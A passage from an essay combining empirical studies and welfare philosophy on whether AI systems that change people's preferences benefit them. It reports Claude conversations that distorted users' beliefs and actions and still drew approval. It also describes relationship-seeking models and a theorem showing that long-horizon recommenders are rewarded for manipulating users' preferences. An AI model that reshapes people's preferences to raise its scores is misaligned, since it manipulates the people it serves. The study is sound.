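None of the four settings measures a change in lasting preferences. The users in the therapy conversations wanted drugs from the start, the travellers acquired a false belief about their tickets, and in the political conversations the chatbot only adapted to the user. The advice setting comes closest, because an undecided person chooses something they might not otherwise have chosen, but the experiment records only the choice, not whether they now want different things.

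*RLHS* (2025) describes a similar problem with shopping assistants that learn from ratings customers give before finding out whether a product does what they need. The assistant can get higher ratings by raising customers' expectations. Someone who buys the wrong television on its advice has made a bad prediction about how to get what they want, but their preferences haven't changed.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

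If people approve of being influenced and regret it later, a system trained on their approval will learn to influence them in ways they regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in real use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them work. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They first looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user let it decide what was right. They then looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

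Severe potential for distortion and signs of actual distortion were both rare. The most common severe category, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Signs of actually distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent (about 720 conversations), and signs of actually distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). The researchers detected no distorted value judgements in this sample.

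Value judgements are the category nearest to changed preferences, but that last result offers little reassurance, because the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone like Marta, who is glad of her new values, would not do that. The researchers warn that distortion can occur without the person noticing, so their figures are probably lower bounds.

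To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions each got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs of actual distortion, approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users whom the researchers examined continued to hold them. Approval was well below average if the assistant had distorted value judgements or actions. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me."

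This is the best evidence so far that people approve of what they later regret, but it is weaker than it looks. The study did not follow the same people from approval to regret. The classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions, so low ratings in that group were almost guaranteed. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case a system that refused to make decisions for people would go against their preferences.

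They also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer and then used to train assistants. They used 360 prompts written to get an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answer that the preference model scored highest, from as many as 32, did not much change how often this happened. This result is less alarming than the users' raw ratings, but it also means that the model provided little protection.

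A better test would ask the same person twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that records someone's immediate opinion of a chatbot's answer and asks again after they have had to act on the answer. In a two-week trial the two opinions sometimes differed, but eight participants are too few to show how often people change their minds.

### Changes in what people say they want

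A few recent experiments measure real people's preferences before and after they use an AI system. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Of the 944 people in the final sample, 529 talked to an AI. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to it made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

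Participants were randomly assigned to talk to the AI, so the five-minute experiments are good evidence that the conversation caused the change. It is less clear that participants changed in the way Marta did. Before the conversation, they expected an AI to give less emotional support than a human. If they found it kinder than expected, they learned something about how to get what they already wanted. The AI also had no incentive to win them over, since its instructions were only to be supportive and empathetic.

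A change in beliefs explains less of the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In randomised trials with 3,534 participants, researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, people's desire to continue ("wanting") stopped matching how much they enjoyed the conversations ("liking"), and the use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. If someone's desire for an experience persists without a matching pleasure, the desire probably doesn't come from having discovered how good the experience is. This case is closer to heroin than to Marta's bees, which made her happy. Theories of welfare can also disagree about it, because a preference-satisfaction theorist may count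 satisfying the desire as a benefit even if it brings no pleasure, while a hedonist would not.

Values may be harder to change for long. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The chatbots were told not to make recommendations or argue for any values. Even so, on a standard questionnaire, participants who had talked to one gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones than those who had only read the list. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. It had almost vanished by the next task, which participants did without AI, so the conversation probably changed which values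 were on their minds rather than the values themselves.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. A moral judgement about a case differs from a preference about how to live, although one may well lead to the other.

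*Constructive Alignment* cites two large experiments on real platforms. In one, altering what appeared in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The results show that platforms affect people on a large scale, but they concern mood, opinion and behaviour rather than preferences.

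There is also some evidence that preferences remain stable. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. The share using language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. When shown their old descriptions, 92.0 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Almost half edited them, but the edits were mostly small. People may be inclined to agree with what they wrote, and how they want a chatbot to behave is a narrow part of what they want from life. Still, if two years of much heavier use had thoroughly reshaped these preferences, we would expect more people to have noticed.

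## The view that satisfied preferences count whatever produced them

In the simulation of recommenders, the system that planned ahead changed its users' preferences and then scored highest by the new ones. If those scores had measured how well each system satisfied real people's preferences, the view that satisfied preferences count whatever produced them would imply that this system did those people more good than its rivals did.

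Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version of this theory in three claims. The first concerns basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Satisfying one is good in itself for the person who has it, and frustrating one is bad. The second is that the size of the good or the harm equals the intensity of the desire. The third is that the welfare in a life is the sum of these goods and harms:

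welfare = Σ (intensity of satisfied desires) − Σ (intensity of frustrated desires).

Heathwood adds that the person must still want the thing while getting it. Someone who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, after losing interest in it, gains nothing. Marta still wants to finish her book while she drinks the coffee, but once that desire has gone, this condition means the unfinished book no longer counts against her well-being.

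None of the three claims refers to where a desire came from. Heathwood discusses a man who buys a gadget because of late-night advertising. Such a buyer often loses interest when the parcel arrives, or overspends and has to give up other things he wants, so the theory can explain why these purchases are usually bad for people. But if the man is glad to have the gadget and stays glad, Heathwood concludes that it has made him better off, and thinks it would be paternalistic to deny this. He treats brainwashing the same way. In his view, calling a desire "inauthentic" can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and Marta's wish to keep bees doesn't conflict with anything she now wants.

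(Heathwood believes that this simple version is probably false, but for an unrelated reason. It counts the satisfaction of desires about remote events, such as the recovery of a stranger you once met on a train.)

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, combines a theory of this kind with what he calls the Standard View of Prudence. On this view, you have a prudential reason to do something if and only if it would produce something good for you, and the reason is as strong as the good is large. Together, the two views imply that if changing your desires would lead to as much satisfaction as changing the world, you have equally strong reasons to do either.

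### Why prudence is neutral about Faith's pill

Heathwood's positive argument applies this view to Faith. If she takes the pill, she will value being a pilot as much as she would have valued being an astronaut, and for as long. The two lives are therefore equally good for her, and she has no prudential reason to prefer either.

To resist the conclusion, we must either deny that the lives are equally good for Faith or hold that it can be imprudent for her to choose an option that would leave her just as well off. Dorsey takes the second course by disregarding preferences that she will have only if she takes the pill. Heathwood finds it paradoxical to separate prudence from welfare, and he argues that our reaction to the case changes if further thought, rather than a pill, would change her mind.

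He also offers a case where an induced preference clearly seems to count. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him permanently. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't now care what weather he lives in, or even whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold, and he will stay there. It seems obvious that he should choose Drug C, but the only reason to choose it over Drug W is a preference that Drug C would create.

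The case is convincing, but it shows less than Heathwood needs. Steven had no earlier preference about the weather that the new one could displace. We can agree that an induced preference counts when nothing opposes it and still doubt that it can make up for the loss of an ambition someone already has. Faith's case depends entirely on the premise that she would be equally well off. A theory that counts only what people want at the time makes this premise easy to accept, because her ambition cannot be frustrated once she has lost it.

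The neutrality also disappears if life as a pilot would satisfy Faith even slightly more than life as an astronaut, because the Standard View then implies that she has more reason to take the pill.

### The machine and the forced pill

The view is hardest to accept where the gain in satisfaction is largest. Forrester's desire machine makes people want everything that actually happens, so none of their desires are frustrated. The view therefore implies that entering the machine is the best thing most people could do for themselves.

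Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a similar device, the preference adjustment machine. It first deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates the strongest possible preference for every fact. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person passionately wants it to be even. Zinke uses the machine to argue against preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that an action is good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. A preference utilitarian should enter the machine and put everyone else into it too.

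In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Arneson is forced to take a pill that gives him a new life of reading science. The view also counts this as a benefit, because his new life is, by stipulation, more satisfying than his old one. Forcing him frustrates his desire to refuse the pill, but he has that desire only until the pill works, and the years of satisfaction afterward easily outweigh a few minutes of horror.

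Heathwood answers such cases with an argument he developed for people with degrading or pointless desires. We judge lives on several scales, including welfare, virtue, dignity and achievement, and we want the people we love to do well on all of them. The people in the desire machine may be very well off and still lead lives we would not wish on anyone. A theory of welfare also does not imply that we ought to put them there, since it covers only what is good for a person, and other principles determine whether our actions are moral.

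This answer works quite well for the desire machine, whose occupants have become passive and want every injustice, but less well for Arneson, because reading science is neither degrading nor pointless. Someone who still thinks the pill is bad *for Arneson* is not obviously confusing his welfare with his dignity. In Marta's case the answer is hardly needed, since keeping bees is a good life by most standards. The only remaining objection is that it isn't the life she wanted, and on Heathwood's theory that doesn't matter once she has stopped wanting that life.

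### Pleasure and life satisfaction

These problems do not by themselves favour the best-known rival theories that rely on people's states of mind. St. Jules specifies that the pill increases Arneson's pleasure and life satisfaction as well as the satisfaction of his desires. A hedonist must therefore agree that the pill is good for him, and must also be neutral between Faith's two lives if they would be equally pleasant.

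Life-satisfaction theories equate a person's welfare with their own judgement of how their life is going overall. Social scientists usually measure this by asking people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. On such a theory, a pill that raised someone's sincere answer from 6 to 10 and changed nothing else would give them an excellent life.

Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, shows that the theory can reach this result without a pill. If each person has the final say on how well their life is going, anyone can live as well as possible by deciding that they do, and their reason could be that two is a prime number. Plant calls this the automaximisation objection. He reports that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. He also points out that governments could stop trying to make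 people richer or healthier and instead encourage them to rate their lives more highly.

L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of life-satisfaction theories, adds a condition that seems designed for these cases. A person's approval of their life counts only if it is authentic, which requires that they are suitably informed and that they formed the approval in a normal way, without manipulation. The information requirement does not exclude Marta's approval, because her friend has told her everything and she is still delighted, but the manipulation requirement does. The theory then excludes her approval because of its origin, which abandons the idea that satisfaction counts whatever produced it. It is also unclear whether the condition excludes Arneson's approval if he takes the pill knowingly, since nobody manipulates him.

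### Parfit's drug and preferences about a whole life

In the 1980s Derek Parfit devised a case against theories that add up satisfied desires. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) discusses the case at length. Parfit imagines making you an addict with a single injection and telling you that he is doing you a favour. From then on, you wake every morning with an intense craving for another dose. The craving is neither enjoyable nor unpleasant, but it becomes agonising if you go an hour without a dose. He keeps you fully supplied, so that never happens. The doses feel neither good nor bad, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

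You would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would always regret it. But these desires may be much weaker than the craving. Suppose the craving has an intensity of 9 each day and your wish to be free of the addiction has an intensity of 3. On a theory that adds up satisfactions, you gain 9 − 3 = 6 a day, or 65,700 over thirty years. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has done you a great favour, which is hard to believe.

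Hedonism avoids this result because the drug adds no pleasure. Heathwood avoids it by distinguishing desire as a disposition to try to get something from desire as genuine attraction to it. He proposes that only desires of the second kind contribute to welfare. The addict pursues the injection every morning but need not find it appealing, in which case getting it is no benefit. The proposal is plausible for cravings, but it doesn't exclude desires created by a drug that produces genuine attraction. Heathwood still counts desires that people have not formed autonomously, so Marta's desire to keep bees counts because she is genuinely attracted to beekeeping.

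Parfit suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. You might prefer a life without addiction even though it contains fewer satisfied desires. If that preference determines which life is better, the drug does not benefit you.

Heathwood objects that this reintroduces a problem that adding up desires had solved. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five other people. You preferred this outcome to the one in which you live, so a theory based on your preferences between whole outcomes seems to imply that dying was best for you. A theory that adds up satisfactions does not imply this, because by dying you lose the satisfactions you would have had later. Plant objects that a dog cannot have preferences about its life as a whole, so on a purely global theory nothing we do to a dog can be bad for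 it.

The appeal to global preferences faces a more direct difficulty when people later approve of the change. It handles Parfit's drug only because the drug doesn't change the addict's global preferences, so the addict still thinks a life of addiction is worse. Marta's drug also changes her opinion of whole lives. Before the coffee, she would have said that a life spent finishing the book was better than one spent with bees, and in the spring she says the opposite. Her global preferences conflict just as her ordinary ones do, so the theory again needs to specify whether her earlier or later preferences count.

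Plant argues that life-satisfaction theories and global preference theories are the same view, and mentions two ways to specify it. One, like real-time scoring, adds up a person's satisfaction with their life at each moment. The other, like final scoring, gives special weight to one moment, such as the deathbed. A sufficiently thorough pill would do well on both. It would do badly if we always used the person's earlier view of their life, but the idea of a global preference gives us no reason to do that.

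Adding preferences about preferences does not help either. Marta may want nobody to interfere with her wish to write. Zinke replies on behalf of the utilitarian that anyone who wants to change her should then start at the highest level, removing the preference against interference before the wish to write. If there is no highest level, they should change every level at once. This method would not work on a preference that refers to itself, such as the preference that nobody change *this very preference*, because removing it would violate it. But that would frustrate only one preference, and a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it.

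### Four defences and St. Jules's replies

Defenders of the view can say that forcing the pill on Arneson is good for him but violates a moral constraint against altering people without their consent. St. Jules replies that a constraint on my own conduct gives me no reason to stop other people from doing the same thing. We could add a reason to stop them, but he then asks what purpose such constraints serve if they keep us from doing what is better for the person they protect. His reply is not decisive, because we already let competent adults refuse operations that would benefit them, and few people find this pointless. But the defence still implies that the pill is good for Arneson, and if someone swallows it by accident, defenders have no violation to condemn.

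A second defence appeals to consequences. In practice, we can rarely be confident that a change will benefit someone who refuses it, and a society that permits such changes loses trust and cooperation. St. Jules thinks these are probably good reasons. They would justify strict rules against real manipulation, and for many practical purposes that may be enough. But they do not apply to the original case, which assumes a certain gain and no side effects. Even then, St. Jules denies that the pill would be good for Arneson.

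Another response is that Arneson's two lives are too different to compare. This would remove any welfare-based reason to prevent the change. As St. Jules points out, it would probably also make it hard to compare the welfare of different people, who often differ as much as Arneson and his altered self do. St. Jules has some sympathy with that result, but most utilitarians could not accept it. The response also undermines Heathwood's positive argument, because if we cannot compare lives lived with different values, we cannot say that Faith would be *equally* well off in both.

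Finally, a defender might say that the person who wakes up after the pill is not Arneson. If so, the pill doesn't benefit him, because it ends his life and the new satisfactions belong to someone else. St. Jules regards identity over time as a matter of degree, depending on how many memories and dispositions you inherit from your past self. By that standard, Marta is still largely the same person in the spring, because she remembers the book, recognises her friend and has lost only one ambition. The defence therefore fits only changes that replace most of a person's mind. Even then, it doesn't help a utilitarian, who counts satisfactions regardless of who has them. St. Jules compares changing someone's attitudes with killing them and creating someone happier. A theory that lets new satisfactions outweigh old ones within a life has the same structure as one that lets a new person make up for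 the loss of another.

### Can a preference utilitarian tell good changes from bad ones?

A blanket ban on changing preferences would also be a mistake. Zinke gives the example of Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents cannot satisfy her preference, so they do well to encourage an interest in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé wants to go to the sea. They want to go together and can afford only one trip, so a friend who helps one of them warm to the other's choice benefits them both.

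Zinke therefore defends what she calls liberal preference utilitarianism, which allows us to satisfy preferences by changing either the world or the preferences. To avoid the preference adjustment machine, it needs a further principle to determine which changes are acceptable. As an example, she suggests that we satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. As expected, this principle allows Ann's parents to redirect her but doesn't allow Marta's friend to drug her, because Marta could have finished the book.

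However, a preference utilitarian has no reason to adopt the principle. If the only moral good is total satisfaction, existing preferences have no priority over ones we could create. The natural reasons for prioritising existing preferences concern autonomy, personal identity or being the author of one's own preferences, and none of these has value in itself under preference utilitarianism. Zinke fears that most variants of the principle will face the same problem.

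A utilitarian could reply that following the principle tends to produce more satisfaction in the long run, because people who meddle with preferences make mistakes. But this again defends the principle by its consequences, and the defence weakens as the people or systems doing the meddling get better at predicting the results.

### Real-time scoring over a long horizon

An AI system that uses real-time scoring, which judges each moment by the preferences held at that moment, follows almost the same rule as Heathwood's theory. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning already do this implicitly, because each click or view that they count as a reward reflects the user's state of mind at the time. (Clicks are a cruder measure than Heathwood would want, since people click on things that do not attract them in his sense.)

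Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when such a system will change people. It applies to a simplified setting with these features:

- There is a finite number of situations, and the person has one of two reward functions, an original one and an induced one.
- The result of every action is certain.
- The original function changes to the induced one only if the system takes a particular "influence action" in a situation that it can reach.
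- The change is permanent.

Let r₁ be the average reward per step that some policy can earn indefinitely after the change, judged by the induced preferences. Let r₀ be the highest average that the system can earn if it never makes the change, judged by the original preferences. Theorem 1 states that if

r₁ − r₀ > ε

for some positive margin ε, then every policy that is optimal under real-time scoring influences the person, provided that the system plans far enough ahead.

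The reasoning is that changing someone causes a limited loss of satisfaction, while the gain keeps growing. Suppose that life with the book satisfies Marta by 5 units a month and life with the bees by 6, and that drugging her causes a one-off loss of 100 units because she hates the idea. After *n* months the total is 5*n* if the system leaves her alone and 6*n* − 100 if it drugs her, so the totals are equal at 100 months. A system that plans over five years leaves her alone, and one that plans over thirty years drugs her, since 6 × 360 − 100 = 2,060 is more than 5 × 360 = 1,800. If the bees satisfied her by only 5.1 units a month, the system would drug her only if it planned more than 1,000 months ahead, but a long enough horizon would still outweigh any finite initial loss.

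The theorem gives a sufficient condition for influence to be optimal, but influence can also be optimal when that condition isn't met. Bob's case doesn't meet it, because he returns to his natural outlook when the system does nothing, yet constant influence scores highest from the third step onwards. Faith's case doesn't meet it either, because the two averages are equal. The system leaves her alone if changing her carries any penalty.

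Making systems short-sighted may not solve the problem, because Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and only a system that optimizes for longer-term results will take that disillusionment into account. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason.

Real-time scoring can also recommend a change that the person opposes both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues note that its best policy may differ from one that all of a person's reward functions agree on. Suppose a person initially values a step without influence at 1 and a step with influence at 0, and influencing them once permanently changes these values to 10 and 9. Over three steps, never influencing them is best by both the original preferences (3 against 2 for influencing them once)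 and the induced ones (30 against 29). But real-time scoring gives 3 for never influencing them and 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 for influencing them at the first step. The system makes the change because the altered person assigns higher numbers to both kinds of step.

Heathwood's theory would agree with the system if the numbers measured the intensity of satisfied desires. A defender could say that the altered person is better off, and that people can be wrong about what is good for them. But the defender can no longer appeal to the person's later approval, because in this case there isn't any.

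## The view that the preferences a person already has come first

Real-time scoring fully counts the satisfactions that a change in someone's preferences creates. Several philosophers hold that those satisfactions do not count, or rarely count for enough, and all conclude that Faith should become an astronaut. Dale Dorsey argues from a theory of what gives us reasons, defenders of "preference-affecting" views argue from a theory of what counts as a benefit, and Xiang Yu argues from a fuller account of what Faith wants.

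### Dorsey's theory of prudential reasons

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), Dorsey discusses why prudence seems neutral about cases like Faith's. He blames the assumption that the strength of a prudential reason for an action is determined by the total welfare the action would produce.

Dorsey's alternative relies on what he calls a prudential ordering, a ranked list of the things that would benefit a person at a particular time. On a preference-satisfaction theory, the list contains whatever the person wants at that time, with the strongest desires at the top. Faith's list includes being an astronaut, and we can assume for simplicity that it doesn't include being a pilot. She has prudential reason to bring about the things on her list, but the pill brings about none of them, because it only changes what the list will contain. Dorsey concludes that changing one's future ordering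 is "aprudent", meaning that prudential reasons count neither for nor against it.

People have different lists at different times, so the theory also has to specify which lists matter. Heathwood tries several readings. If only the list at the time of the decision matters, Faith should become an astronaut, but Dorsey holds that past and future lists matter just as much. If they all matter, the theory can again favor the pill, because it supports whichever choice Faith makes. If she takes the pill, being a pilot will be on every list she has for the rest of her life, so she will have had most reason to take it. If she becomes an astronaut instead, being a pilot will never be on any of her lists, so she will have had no reason to take the pill.

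Dorsey rejects reasons that an action creates for itself. In his view, a fact cannot count in favour of an action if it becomes a reason only when the person performs the action. Heathwood adds this restriction and arrives at a theory with a long name, Temporally Neutral Choice-Independent Goodsism:

- You have a prudential reason to perform an action if and only if it would bring about something that is, was or will be on one of your prudential orderings *whether or not you perform the action*.
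- The strength of the reason depends on how many of these orderings include the thing, and on how high it ranks in them.

Being an astronaut meets the condition because it is already on Faith's list, whatever she does next, while being a pilot fails because it would be on her list only if she took the pill. Faith therefore has prudential reason to become an astronaut and none to take the pill.

Since Faith would be equally well off in either life, Dorsey's theory separates what is prudent from what is best for her. Heathwood points out that anyone who shares Dorsey's intuition can avoid this separation by adopting Sidgwick's view, which ranks futures by how strongly the person now desires them, when informed. Faith now wants the astronaut's life more, so that life is better for her, and the prudent choice can still be whichever life is best. But this makes the theory of welfare odd, because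 a life that Faith would love while living it ranks low due to what she wanted on the day she chose.

### Burmese food, violins and height

*A Theory of Prudence* is harder to defend in cases where a new preference obviously ought to count. In one such case, the cure for Steven's depression will leave him preferring either cold or warm weather. He will want to live in cold Fargo only if he takes Drug C, so on Heathwood's reconstruction, living there gives him no reason to take the drug.

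Xiang Yu, in *Hidden Desires*, gives three more counterexamples:

- You like Japanese food and have never tried Burmese food, so you would rather have Japanese tonight. If you tried Burmese food, you would love it and want it far more than you have ever wanted Japanese.
- You want to be a violinist but have no musical talent. As a violinist you would be poor and think badly of yourself. You are very good at engineering, and as an engineer you would be happy and financially secure.
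- A man strongly wants to be taller, and nothing can make him taller. If he could come to want the height he has, a permanent frustration would become a satisfaction.

Yu thinks that in each case the person has at least some prudential reason to change what they want, which Dorsey has to deny.

The first two counterexamples are less damaging to Dorsey's view than they seem. Someone who has never eaten Burmese food probably already wants to eat things they will enjoy, and the aspiring violinist already wants self-respect and enough money to live on. They have these desires whatever they do, so Dorsey can say that the desires give one a reason to try the restaurant and the other a reason to take up engineering. The man who wants to be taller may also want to stop being miserable about his height, which would give him a reason to change his preference. But if his height never troubles him and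 he would simply prefer to be taller, it is not obvious that he has any reason to change. Steven is the better counterexample because his depression has removed the background desires that Dorsey could otherwise appeal to.

Dorsey's equal treatment of past desires causes a separate problem. Richard Brandt imagined a boy of six who decides that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty, he no longer wants to, and it is hard to believe that the boy's desire gives him any reason to get on. Andrew Franklin-Hall, writing in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2024), adds the case of a permanently unconscious patient. She had wanted for many years to be kept alive in all circumstances, but changed her mind last year. If desires count for more the longer people held them, her old desire outweighs her most recent one.

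### No credit for new satisfactions

A preference-affecting view changes the theory of benefit instead. St. Jules, citing earlier work by Barry, Bykvist and Dietz, describes such a view as one on which satisfying existing preferences is good, but creating new preferences that will be satisfied is neutral.

The formula adapts Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan about population, that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, a couple who decide against having a child have not deprived anyone, however happy the child would have been. If they do have the child, its happiness matters. The view also explains why killing someone and creating a happier person in their place is not an improvement, since the new person's happiness does not make up for the death. A preference-affecting view applies the same rule to preferences within one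 life. Marta's friend has removed one preference and created another, and satisfying the new one does not make up for losing the old one.

In the earlier thirty-year example, adding up all satisfactions gave 2,060 for drugging Marta and 1,800 for leaving her alone. On a preference-affecting view, the 2,160 units from the bees don't count. That leaves a loss of 100 if she is drugged and 1,800 units from the book if she isn't, and the result would be the same if the bees gave her 600 units a month instead of 6.

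This result requires rejecting Heathwood's condition that a desire counts only while the person still has it. St. Jules holds instead that changing people against their wishes is worse for them if it is worse according to the attitudes they have or would otherwise have had. The book therefore still counts after the drug has removed Marta's wish to write it.

St. Jules argues that Arneson's refusal to take the pill differs from a young man's refusal to save for his old age. We think the young man is wrong about his own good because he neglects what he will want later, and a defender of the pill might say the same of Arneson. But the young man will want money at seventy whatever he does now, while Arneson will have the new attitudes only if he takes the pill. If he refuses, there is no later Arneson whose wishes he has ignored. If we leave him alone, we treat him at every moment as he then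 wants to be treated, whereas if we force him, we fail to do so at the moment of forcing, even though he approves afterwards.

The view allows some changes to a person's preferences. St. Jules thinks a pill could be better for someone if the attitudes they would have *without* it favour taking it, for instance because they would otherwise suffer badly and wish they had taken it. People who change their own tastes through practice usually want to change them, so these cases are not an objection to the view.

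Its defenders still have to decide which preferences count as already there. Population ethics offers three answers, and each can be applied to preferences:

| Version | Preferences that count | Saving for old age | Drugging Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentist | Those people have now | Gives no weight to what the young man will want at seventy | Her wish to write counts, and her wish to keep bees does not |
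| Necessitarian | Those that will exist whatever we do | Counts what he will want at seventy | The same |
| Actualist | Those that people actually have at some time | Counts what he will want at seventy | Her wish to keep bees counts only if she is in fact drugged |

The presentist version makes it hard to explain ordinary prudence. The actualist version brings back the problem that led Dorsey to exclude choice-dependent reasons, because Marta's wish to keep bees counts if her friend chooses to give her the drug. St. Jules nevertheless leans towards an actualist version. He adds the condition that new attitudes must not fully make up for losses measured by the old ones, at least in cases like Arneson's, but this states the desired result more than it explains it. The necessitarian version is closest to Dorsey's theory and shares its difficulty with Steven, whose preference for cold weather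 exists only if he takes one of the two drugs.

One solution is to count new frustrations as bad without counting new satisfactions as good. Many people think that it is wrong to create a miserable child but that there is no duty to create a happy one. Similarly, we could say that Drug W is bad for Steven because it would create a frustrated preference, while Drug C is neither good nor bad for him because the preference it would create is satisfied. He should then take Drug C, as Heathwood says.

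But if new frustrations count and new satisfactions do not, a new desire can make a person worse off but never better off. A woman who falls in love with the piano will sometimes be frustrated by how badly she plays, and nothing she enjoys about it could compensate. A defender could let the satisfactions of a new preference offset its *own* frustrations but not the loss of older preferences. Learning the piano would then usually be neutral, and could be good for her only if it served something she already wanted, such as pleasure or company. Most of us think someone who acquires a love of music has gained more than that, and I cannot see how a preference-affecting view could agree without giving some credit for new satisfactions.

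St. Jules considers a mixed view, on which a change is an improvement only if the gain in satisfaction exceeds some threshold. He rejects it because a large enough gain would still justify forcing the pill on Arneson. He also accepts that his own view makes preventing human extinction a lower priority than it would be if we counted the value of future people's happy lives, since people who never exist have no preferences to frustrate.

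### The desires the stories leave out

*Hidden Desires* keeps the ordinary theory, on which new satisfactions count in full, and argues that Faith would be worse off if she took the pill. Dorsey's story mentions only one of her desires. Yu thinks that readers also attribute three others to her, because they have them themselves:

- A desire to keep the desires that are central to her identity. We do not mind losing a taste for crisps, but a lifelong supporter of the Boston Red Sox wants to go on supporting them.
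- A desire not to have her mind changed by artificial means. You would be happy to find that friends had taught you to love classical music, and uneasy to find that a medicine had done it.
- A desire for a meaningful life. Yu borrows an account from Antti Kauppinen, on which a life is meaningful if it is fitting to be proud of it, as when someone sets a goal, works for it and succeeds. Faith would be giving up at the last minute for no apparent reason.

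Faith need not have thought about any of this to have one of the three desires. On most theories of desire, a disposition to feel repelled by a prospect, or to act to prevent it, is enough. Any one of the three desires would break the tie.

Yu gives her desire to be an astronaut a strength of 5 and a single hidden desire a strength of 3. We can work out how well each option would satisfy her, including in a version where the pill also gives her a "counter-desire", such as a wish to have lost her old ambition:

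| Version of the case | Becomes an astronaut | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden desire | 5 | 5 |
| One hidden desire | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Pill adds a counter-desire of strength 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Pill adds a counter-desire of strength 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

Yu accepts that prudence is neutral in the last version. Self-respect might still give Faith a reason to honour her commitments, so neutrality about her interests does not settle what she should do overall.

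The third row depends on an assumption Heathwood would reject. It subtracts 3 for a frustrated hidden desire, but a thorough pill would remove that desire too. If we count frustrations only while the desire lasts, the pill scores 5 + 3 = 8 and the tie returns. Yu has a possible answer. Some desires are conditional on their own survival, such as a desire to see a film tonight, which lapses if you no longer feel like going. A desire to *keep* caring about something can hardly be conditional in this way, since losing that desire is part of what the person wants to avoid. This answer is plausible, but it requires a theory on which desires can go unsatisfied after they have disappeared. Such a theory is closer to the preference-affecting view than it first appears.

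Yu holds that if Faith has no hidden desires, she should be neutral about the pill, and that she should take it if she actually wants to be rid of the desires that define her. Yu compares her with a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could equally well come to want vanilla and get that. Nobody thinks the child must stick with chocolate. Yu suspects we resist the same conclusion about Faith only because we cannot really imagine an adult with so few desires about her own mind.

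This explains our reaction to Faith rather well, since even a weak hidden desire can break a tie. It explains our reactions to Arneson and Marta less well, because their options are not tied. St. Jules stipulates that Arneson's gain outweighs any such desires. Marta hates the thought of losing interest in her book, but on Yu's theory, enough years of slightly greater satisfaction would outweigh her horror.

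### Children and people with dementia

If existing preferences come first, it is hard to say how parents should raise a child, whose most important preferences do not exist yet. A presentist has to side with a six-year-old who wants to give up learning to read. Dorsey's theory and the necessitarian view do better, because they count what the child will want under any upbringing, including health, money and the ability to read. But much of what an adult loves depends on what her parents chose. A girl may come to love the cello if she has cello lessons, or swimming if she joins a swimming club. On these views, her parents can consider what she wants now and what will be useful to her whatever she becomes, but they cannot count a future love as a reason for the choice that would produce it.

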